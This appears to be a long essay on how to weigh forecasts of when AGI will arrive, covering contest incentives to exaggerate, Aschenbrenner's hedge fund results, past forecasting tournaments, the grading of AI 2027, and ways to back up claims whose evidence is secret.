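### How competition rewards exaggeration

Giving a prize only to the winner also undermines proper scoring rules, because contestants then try to come first rather than maximise their expected score. LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* summarises a 2007 paper by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which competing forecasters do best by stating extreme probabilities.

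The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen studied a contest to predict a quantity, which could be a date. In their model, as described in *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), a very large number of forecasters start from the same public opinion. Each then receives a private clue and announces a figure without seeing anyone else's. Whoever comes closest to the truth wins a prize, shared with anyone who ties. An honest forecast is the most likely to be right, but fewer rivals share the prize when the truth is far from public opinion, so each forecaster gains by leaning further toward the private clue than the evidence justifies.

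How much further depends on the quality of the clue. Let k be the variance of public opinion divided by the variance of the clue's error, so that a small k means a poor clue. The weights that a forecaster gives the clue are:

Honest forecast: k / (1 + k)

Contest forecast: (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

Suppose that public opinion centres on 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and that an engineer's private clue points to 2030 with a standard deviation of 20 years. Then k is 1/4. The honest weight is 20%, which gives 2046, and the contest weight is 39%, which gives 2042. If the clue were as reliable as public opinion, the weights would be 50% and 62%. Competition therefore inflates the weight on a poor clue proportionally more than the weight on a good one. A reader who knew k could work back from 2042 to 2046, but readers seldom know how good the clue was or whether the forecaster was trying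 to win anything.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also modelled a forecaster who wants to be thought well informed and whose audience will check the forecast against the outcome. If the audience took every statement at face value, the forecaster would gain by misreporting. Because the audience allows for this, the forecaster can convey at most which way their private information points, not how strongly. For example, they could convey that a technology will arrive sooner than people think, but not that it will arrive four years sooner. If public opinion is firm enough, they can't convey anything.

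Concern for reputation can make forecasters bold or cautious. In a model by Prendergast and Stole that Valsecchi also covers, forecasters exaggerate their new information early on, because well-informed people's views respond more to evidence. Later they become reluctant to change their minds, since a large revision would suggest that they had been wrong. In another model, by Scharfstein and Stein, forecasters copy each other so that they can share the blame for a mistake. A newcomer trying to build a reputation may therefore overstate a disagreement with the consensus that established experts understate.

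These models describe people who calculate their own interests closely, and they don't show that any particular claimant exaggerates. The reputation theory has some laboratory support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but also behaved in ways it doesn't predict.

### What Aschenbrenner's profits show

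Aschenbrenner backed his forecasts with money by starting a hedge fund in 2024, also called Situational Awareness, which bought shares in suppliers of AI data centres and bet against software companies. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 some people saw him as a rare genius and others, including former OpenAI colleagues, as a lucky novice.

The fund's results could support either view. It lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. It had therefore grown to about 5.4 times its starting value in the first half of the year (1.885 ÷ 0.35). Investors who backed the same person and the same view of AI would have nearly doubled their money by the end of September if they joined in January, but lost almost two-thirds of it if they joined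 in July.

Borrowing magnified the gains and the losses. Fortune (2026) cites a report that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. A fund that borrows three dollars for every dollar of capital can hold four dollars of shares. Before interest, a 110% rise in those shares multiplies its capital by 5.4, and a 25% fall wipes it out.

In July 2026, investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Faber (2026) reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that four of the largest known holdings of Aschenbrenner's fund fell by more than 35% that month, and that its bets against software shares also lost money. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. Its banks demanded more collateral through margin calls, and the fund had to sell its leveraged shares to the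 investment firm Citadel at a discount. Son (2026) reported in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* that the fund's assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, blames risk management and thinks the thesis may well be right. That is a fair view of the technology, since the fund could collapse without AI getting any worse. But anyone who borrows that much is also predicting that prices won't fall by a quarter before the bet pays off, and that prediction was wrong.

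Aschenbrenner could be right about the technology, about prices or about dates, and his fund's results are good evidence only about prices. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) finds substantial support for his forecasts about the technology. But a correct forecast makes money only if other investors haven't already allowed for it. An investor can also profit from a technology that later disappoints, by selling while others are still excited.

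The results are weakest as evidence about dates, because companies that supply data centres profit when other firms build them, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045. Suppose a boom this large had a 60% chance of happening if AGI is coming by 2028 and a 40% chance if it is coming much later. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, so seeing the boom would raise someone's probability of AGI by 2028 from 15% to 21%. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reported that Aschenbrenner told his investors on 24 November 2026 to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. Even much higher profits would have been poor evidence for that date.

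The profits are still too large to ignore. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) lists returns of 67%, 33% and 56% for the last three quarters of 2025. Compounded with the 2026 result, they imply that money invested in April 2025 had grown about 6.5-fold by September 2026, even after the crash. But the fund made much the same bet on AI infrastructure quarter after quarter, so its record is closer to one bold call that came true than to six independent successes. Other managers made concentrated bets on other themes that nobody now discusses.

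The record is also unfinished. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* describes the fund's stake of more than $440 million in the cloud company SharonAI at the end of September. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, and it isn't known whether the fund still held them.

### What accepting a bet reveals

A bet with a fixed stake on a defined event is easier to interpret. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the milestone is met by the agreed date and nothing otherwise, and the claimant buys it for $35. A claimant who thinks the milestone has a 60% chance of being met expects to gain $25. A seller from the group, who puts the chance at 15%, expects to gain $20. The claimant can't lose more than $35, no lender can force a sale, and the payment doesn't depend on what other investors come to believe.

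Buying the contract at $35 suggests only that the claimant puts the probability above 35%. Offering it at several prices would reveal more, since someone who buys at $55 but refuses at $65 probably puts the probability at around 60%. Contracts with different deadlines would show how the claimant spreads that probability over the years, which nobody can work out from a hedge fund's accounts.

People sometimes accept or refuse a bet for reasons other than their confidence in the forecast. A claimant might be willing to lose $1,000 for the publicity. A sincere one might refuse because the money would be tied up for years, because they distrust the judge, or because they expect AGI to make money much less useful. A claimant also has reason to be cautious if a well-informed stranger is eager to take the other side, since the stranger may know something the claimant doesn't.

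If the claimant wins, the likelihood ratio is 4 whether the stake was $10 or $1 million. A bigger stake shows more commitment, but it doesn't make the outcome stronger evidence of insight. A good forecaster can still badly misjudge how much to stake. The Free Press' *How to Lose 35 Billion* likens Aschenbrenner's approach to "going full Kelly". The Kelly rule sets the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run, if the bettor's probabilities are right. Under this rule, a claimant who puts the chance at 60% would stake 38% of their money on the $35 contract. If the true chance is only 35%, a bettor who keeps doing this will typically lose about 12% of their money per bet, even though the price is fair.

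Losing a bet doesn't always change the loser's mind either. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who feared that a growing population would run short of resources, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would get more expensive over the next ten years. They got cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque. But one decade of metal prices couldn't settle their argument about population, and *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) says each man became more dogmatic as he gathered information for his own side.

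## What past forecasts of technology and AI show

A claimant's own record is usually short, so it helps to know how well people have predicted technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviews the few studies that have measured this. Fye and colleagues (2013) called a forecast successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon before or after the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 that a technology would arrive in 2010 was successful if it arrived between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer forecasts did. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them larger errors. A twenty-year forecast could be off by six years in either direction, while a five-year forecast could be off by only a year and a half.

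Kott and Perconti's own study found much higher accuracy. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology was on sale, in use or at least working as a tested prototype, anywhere in the world. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. If every prediction that was at least half right counts as a success, the success rate is 81%. It rises to 89% if ideas that researchers were still pursuing with some success also count.

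These rates can't be compared with the 14%, because they hardly test timing. If a writer in 1995 predicted a technology for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count a success, but Fye and colleagues would count a failure, because they allow an error of only seven and a half years on a 25-year forecast. The 81 predictions also include some near-opposites. One source said that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others expected aircraft to shoot each other down with lasers. About half of such opposing predictions will come true whatever happens. And the study leaves out technologies that arrived unpredicted by any of the writers, which Kott and Perconti consider its most serious limitation. This omission matters here too, because someone who says the consensus is missing something is talking about such cases.

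Accuracy varied greatly by subject. Predictions about sensing, communications and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright (2002) found the same pattern in forecasts from 1967 about the year 2000: about 80% were right in computing and communications, and fewer than half in other fields. Albright's explanation was that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. AI forecasters also have such trends, but they can use them to date AGI only if they know what level of computing power or test performance it requires.

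### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

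| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The likelihood ratios in favour of the experts range from about 2.2 to 3.7. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the combined evidence is a good deal weaker than that. The experts were less wrong, but they still gave these outcomes an average probability of only 25%.

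Over all 38 questions the two groups did about equally well, partly because both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Someone who concluded from the AI questions alone that experts judge dates better would have been wrong about hydrogen.

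Two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend, beat the typical participant. They had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that the median did better than extending the trend. A claimant who beats the consensus may therefore have only extended the trend, so the scorer should include that method among the baselines.

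### Benchmarks, time horizons and revenue

Most forecasters have still underestimated how fast AI would progress, despite having seen much more progress since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with events over about 18 months. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly.

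Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Others come from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people, mostly newsletter readers and followers on X, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI scored their answers. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030.

| Quantity | Median forecast | What happened |
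|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with known answers), end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest) | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest) | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest) | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest) | $30 billion |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, end of 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
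| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The coding result looks worse for the experts than it probably is. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means the model solved five. Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems on a set that size. But the median expert hadn't expected even the lower score until the end of 2030.

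Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had earlier predicted 40% for the end of 2025, which was much faster progress than Todd forecast, even though Todd also expected fast progress. Todd explains that the trend had sped up in 2024, that it wasn't clear whether this would last, and that many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a sensible hedge, but it underestimates progress for as long as the faster trend continues.

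Todd did better on time horizons. Most people expected AI to manage three-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. Todd predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

Even the best recent forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has written some of the best-known AI forecasts, came third out of the 421 participants in the AI Digest survey. Cotra published forecasts for the year on 14 January 2026, and by the next month those on software engineering already felt "much too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

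Forecasts about AI's wider effects have been closer. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The big exception is revenue, which grew nearly fivefold in 2025, though many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

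The superforecasters have also changed their views. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the median expert did. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked many of the same people nine months earlier how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Since then, the superforecasters had raised their estimates about twice as much as the experts had. A claimant who dismisses the superforecasters' dates because of their errors in 2022 is criticising opinions that many of them no longer hold.

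### How forecasters missed the progress in mathematics

The largest error so far concerns mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their combined estimate was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the next edition, from December 2024, the median was about 2054, Todd reports. If the two figures are comparable, the expected date did not get any earlier despite a year of rapid progress.

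In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the list. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Brune and van Erven (2026) write in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* that 2026 will probably be remembered as the year mathematics changed. The researchers waited less than two years for a result they had expected to take about thirty.

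The researchers whose median was 2054 may still have given 2026 some chance, and we can't say how badly they did without knowing how they spread their probabilities. The LEAP panel's forecast is hard to judge for the same reason. Murphy and colleagues report that in August and September 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This has since happened, so the forecast earns a good Brier score. But if the 60% were spread evenly over the fifteen years, at 4 percentage points a year, the panel would have given only about a 5% chance of success by late 2026. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, and calls that estimate "woefully off".

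Very few people named an early date. Todd's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted the breakthrough in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called this "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but this was a single forecast, and many prominent people were making bold forecasts about AI at the time.

The panel members who gave high probabilities are more informative, because they wrote down their reasons. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that they cited the gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad that July and rapid gains on FrontierMath. The members who gave low probabilities could see the same public evidence. The two groups differed over whether a machine that solves hard problems with known answers would soon solve problems that nobody had solved. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving the two kinds of problem. If the optimists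 had any advantage on this question, it therefore seems to have been in how they analyzed the evidence, and they stated their reasoning more than a year before the result.

The wording of a question could still delay credit for a correct early forecast. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so someone who bet on an early date may have to wait for peer review. The question's 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

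### How fast AI 2027's scenario is coming true

AI 2027 is the most detailed of the early forecasts, and two of its authors have graded it themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress up to the end of 2025 at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75%. Both figures are averages of multipliers, and a multiplier works like this:

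pace = months of the scenario's progress that have happened / months that have passed

If the scenario predicted that a company's revenue would double in six months and it took eight, the multiplier is 6/8, or 0.75. A figure of 65% means that an event the scenario placed two years after its start would take a little over three years if the pace held, not that 65% of the predictions came true. At 75%, it would take two years and eight months. Either error is small compared with the disagreement between people who expect AGI in the 2020s and people who expect it in 2050.

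The individual results vary a great deal. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, compared with the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% by the middle of the year, below the predicted 85%. A company worth $500 billion appeared in October instead of June. The length of coding task that AI could handle grew at 1.04 times the rate implied by the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times the rate in the published graph, which showed the wrong trajectory by mistake.

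The average also depends on how it is calculated. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, while averaging by category first gives about 65%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains in a footnote that its authors preferred the second method because they care less about computing power than about what AI can do with it. That choice is reasonable, and it lowered their own grade. By August 2026 the range was 70% to 90%, but *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* had dropped some of the old predictions and changed how it graded others, so not all of the rise reflects faster progress.

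The scenario's lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. This quantity matters most to the scenario because its later stages all depend on AI research accelerating. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, the authors explained that they had overestimated the speed-up when they wrote the scenario in early 2025. They said it had since grown at roughly the rate they expected, but from a lower starting point. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, adds that nobody has a good measurement of the speed-up.

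The scenario's descriptive predictions for 2025 mostly held up, including its prediction of unreliable but useful AI agents that would take instructions and make substantial changes to code. The leading American companies were closer together than it predicted. Its predictions for mid-2026 did worse. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading companies had not reached the level of security it described. Its largest error was about how prominent AI would become in American public opinion.

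The grade is limited evidence for two reasons. First, Todd notes that the scenario described the path its authors thought most likely, not their median, so slower progress than it described doesn't show that their probabilities were wrong. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, well after the scenario's date. Second, a commenter on Second Thoughts observed that AI 2027 contains two stories, one in which AI improves fairly steadily until early 2027 and another in which it automates its own research and improves explosively. Events so far have tested only the first.

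### Aschenbrenner's predictions and the dates of company leaders

Aschenbrenner's essay has done well on technology and badly on politics. Dubach checked it against events up to May 2026. Aschenbrenner had written that letting models think for much longer before they answer would bring a big jump in ability, and OpenAI released o1 a few months later. He expected models to master a test of graduate-level science questions within "the next generation or two". The best score was about 60% when he wrote, and above 94% by May 2026. He also correctly predicted that electricity would hold back American data centres more than chips would, and that companies would turn to natural gas despite their climate pledges.

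He expected the US government to take over the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028, with trillions of dollars from Congress, an alliance of democracies and tighter export controls. The government instead abandoned a major export rule in May 2025 and said in December that it would let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China for a share of the revenue. Some of his deadlines are still to come. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his main predictions in mid-2026 and found three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong, which was that freely available models would fall behind.

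Dubach argues that someone who read the specialist press and chipmakers' presentations could have worked out most of the technical predictions, and that Aschenbrenner's contribution was to combine them into a single story with dates. The prediction about longer thinking is the most likely exception, and Dubach doubts that it was common opinion even inside the laboratories at the time. But if OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months, as Buck wrote, the work existed by late 2023, when Aschenbrenner still worked there. We can't tell from his success whether he had heard about the work or had inferred the prediction from earlier game-playing systems, which is the explanation Dubach prefers.

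Company leaders have missed several well-known dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as failures Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. But it had settled only five forecasts by September 2026, and it chooses the most prominent ones, so the one-in-five success rate it found is weak evidence about leaders in general. Its verdicts are also debatable. Lifland and Kokotajlo made a prediction not very different from Altman's, that AI would work more like an employee in 2025, and judged it fairly accurate.

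Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Stretching that wait by up to three times would give a date as late as the autumn of 2030. But Todd based the rule on short-range statements in hindsight, and nobody has tested it on longer ones.

### Where the early accuracy came from

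Private evidence doesn't seem to explain much of it. Company leaders had the best access to such evidence, but their forecasts were somewhat too early, perhaps because they had an interest in sounding optimistic. The AI Digest's respondents came close on most benchmarks, and few of them could have seen unreleased models. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI but left about a year before AI 2027 came out, so by Buck's estimate of how quickly inside knowledge loses its value, little of his was still useful.

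Extending public trends explains more. It beat most people in the 2022 tournament, and Todd's errors came largely from trusting the recent trend too little. The method is much less reliable for predicting when AGI will arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec used trends in computing power to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010, then revised the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg extended similar trends around the year 2000 and predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 forecast, which also allowed for better algorithms, had a median of 2050.

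Most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from one number. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But the forecast assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by less than 4 and the second by more than 240. Cotra had said she was least sure of her estimate for algorithms. People who extend public trends still have to choose which trends and rates to use, so two people using the same charts can disagree by decades.

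A third possibility is that some forecasters expect everything to happen quickly. From 2022 to 2026 this habit would have produced an excellent record on AI benchmarks. Suppose one forecaster gave each of ten such results an 80% chance because of good evidence, and another did so because they always say 80%. If all ten happen, the likelihood ratio between the two is 1, so neither these results nor a hundred more like them would help show which forecaster had good evidence.

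Only questions on which the fast answer was wrong can distinguish the two forecasters. Suppose the informed forecaster gave five slow-moving developments a 20% chance each, and the other again gave 80%. If none of the five happens, each result favours the informed forecaster by 4 to 1, and together they do so by about 1,000 to 1 if they are independent. The record contains some questions like this, including the cost of hydrogen, SWE-bench Verified and public concern about AI. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated the last two. Aschenbrenner's forecast that the government would take over the laboratories may be another, but it runs until 2028. Todd rightly expected the economy to carry on much as before. But few people have answered enough of these questions to rule out a general tendency to predict fast progress.

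### Why the record doesn't settle the date of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy over three years in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about various catastrophic risks by 2100. Similarly, in Epoch AI's results for 2025, people who gave early dates for AI did about as well as people who gave late ones.

One reason is that people can agree about benchmark results but disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, would both predict rapid gains on benchmarks. But when Epoch AI made its comparison, Lifland expected AGI around 2031, while Erdil thought it was decades away, largely because he considers benchmarks a poor measure of progress toward it.

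Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, are far apart in their latest forecasts even though they share a model and have graded the same predictions. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives their dates for an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human engineers than stop using it, assuming nobody slows development down. Kokotajlo's median is November 2027 and Lifland's is January 2030. Kokotajlo is 90% confident that it will exist by April 2030, while Lifland doesn't reach 90% until 2070.

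The LEAP panel's past errors are a reason to move its 2050 date for AGI earlier, but we can't tell from them by how many years. The median expert expected AI to score 33% on the hard coding problems by the end of 2030, and AI reached that score five years early. But the panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation and sets a limit on cost, and forecasters' errors about the use of AI at work have been much smaller than their errors about tests.

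More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he hasn't. In that case, people who expect AGI in 2035 will still be able to say that nothing has contradicted their forecast.

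## Judging a claim whose evidence is withheld

In a July 2019 blog post called *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years and that many of its reasons were secret. It said that revealing them would help other people build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought he had immediately identified the most likely explanation.

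Taylor argues that people who say AI is near find it easier to raise money, because a project looks more valuable if success is close. One of Taylor's examples is the Human Brain Project. Its founder said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years, and the European Union later funded the project. Secrecy makes the problem worse because outsiders can't check the evidence for mistakes. If an organisation's staff and donors all welcome signs that AGI is near, weak evidence can seem strong to everyone allowed to see it, even if nobody is lying.

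How much weight such a claim deserves depends on how likely organisations without good evidence are to make it. Suppose a reader thinks that 10% of organisations have strong secret evidence, and that 90% of the organisations with such evidence would say so. If 30% of the others would also say so because it helps them raise money, the claim should raise the reader's estimate from 10% to 25%. If only 5% of the others would, the estimate should rise to 67%. The motive to exaggerate therefore greatly weakens the claim as evidence, but it is no reason to lower the estimate below 10%.

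Some claimants do have evidence that they must keep secret. An OpenAI employee who knew about o1 in early 2024 had good reason to expect faster progress but could not have shown outsiders why. Other evidence is dangerous to publish, such as a way to break widely used encryption. Claimants who can't disclose their evidence can still offer several other kinds of support, though each proves less than it may seem to.

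### Sealed predictions

A claimant can use a hash function to commit publicly to a prediction without revealing it. The function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone who has the text can compute the string quickly, but the only practical way to recover the text from the string is to guess texts until one matches. The claimant posts the string now and the text later. If the text produces the posted string, the claimant had that exact wording on the day they posted the string.

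Opening a sealed prediction proves when it was made and what it said, but it doesn't prove insight. A claimant could post 30 sealed predictions, one for each year from 2027 to 2056, and open only the one that came true. To prevent this, the claimant should say at the start how many predictions they have sealed and when they will open each one, and a scorer should count any that stay closed as misses. Having a third party keep the list is safer still, since a claimant could seal other predictions under another name.

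The text must also be hard to guess. In November 2026 the cryptographer Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on a forthcoming Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash, although the title was 16 words long. "AGI by 2031" would take far less guessing. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it, then reveal both. But even an uncracked hash would have shown only that somebody had told Hoskinson the title.

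A sealed prediction doesn't help people who must decide before it is opened, so the claimant should include some predictions that can be checked soon. The engineer who expects AGI by 2036 could seal a few predictions about what the company will publish by next summer. If they come true, the engineer probably does have private evidence, though that evidence may not support the 2036 date.

### Proving that a secret exists

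Cryptographers have a stronger tool, the *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) describes a real use of one. Gidney had found a way to carry out quantum attacks on elliptic curve cryptography, which protects much web traffic, with a tenth of the resources. Some people doubted that publishing the method was wise. In March 2026 Gidney and colleagues at Google instead published a proof that circuits of the stated size exist. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that this let outsiders verify the resources an attack needs without learning how to carry it out.

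The proof was only as reliable as the software that checked it. The security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof of a much better circuit than Google's by exploiting bugs in Google's code, as it describes in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand.

About two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that needed similar resources. He had worked out the key ideas from the team's earlier papers. Gidney now thinks researchers should simply publish, because announcing a secret draws attention to the problem, can help others find a solution by showing that one exists, and lets criminals know whom to threaten. Similarly, if the organisation in Taylor's post has reasons that would help others build AGI, announcing that those reasons exist probably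 helps them a little too. An organisation that feared this enough might say nothing, which is one more reason not to give the announcement much weight.

Few claims about dates can use a proof of this kind, because it needs an exact statement that a computer can check. An AI company might prove that an unreleased model reached a certain score, but not that the score means AGI by 2036. Even within cryptography, some results are much easier to check than others. An attack that runs in a few hours is easy to check, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), because anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. A machine-checked proof helps with a subtler speed-up, but experts may still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

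### Confidential review

A claimant can also show the evidence to a few outsiders and let them report what they think of it. In November 2026, amid online rumours that AI had broken important codes, researchers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such advances (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Anthropic had already given several of the group's members results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new *post-quantum* standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

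The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks after receiving the results. It describes a quantum attack that matters in theory, because enlarging lattice-based systems in a certain way would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. But against the new standards as they are, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. The reviewers therefore recommended continuing the switch to those standards. Readers who knew only that AI had found a new attack could easily have concluded that the switch should stop.

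Anthropic published those results, so other cryptographers could check the reviewers' work. When the evidence stays secret, the public has only the reviewers' word, which is only as reliable as they are competent and independent. It matters who chose them, who paid them, whether they were free to publish an unfavourable verdict and how many people the claimant approached. If a company shows its evidence to ten experts and names only the two it convinced, their endorsement may mean very little. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies to share their failures as well, including which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried. Readers need this information for the same reason they need to see the sealed predictions that failed.

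Reviewers who confirm only that the evidence is real don't tell readers how much it bears on the date. It would be more useful for them to state their own probability for the milestone before and after seeing the evidence. If a reviewer moves from 15% to 25%, the evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in that reviewer's judgement. Moving from 15% to the claimant's 60% would take a ratio of 8.5.

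### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A claimant may instead point to what they have given up because of their forecast. An organisation that cancels all its ten-year projects because it expects AGI in five years clearly believes its forecast, but members of a doomsday sect who sell their houses believe theirs too. As with bets, such sacrifices are evidence that the claimant is sincere, but they do little to show that the forecast is right.

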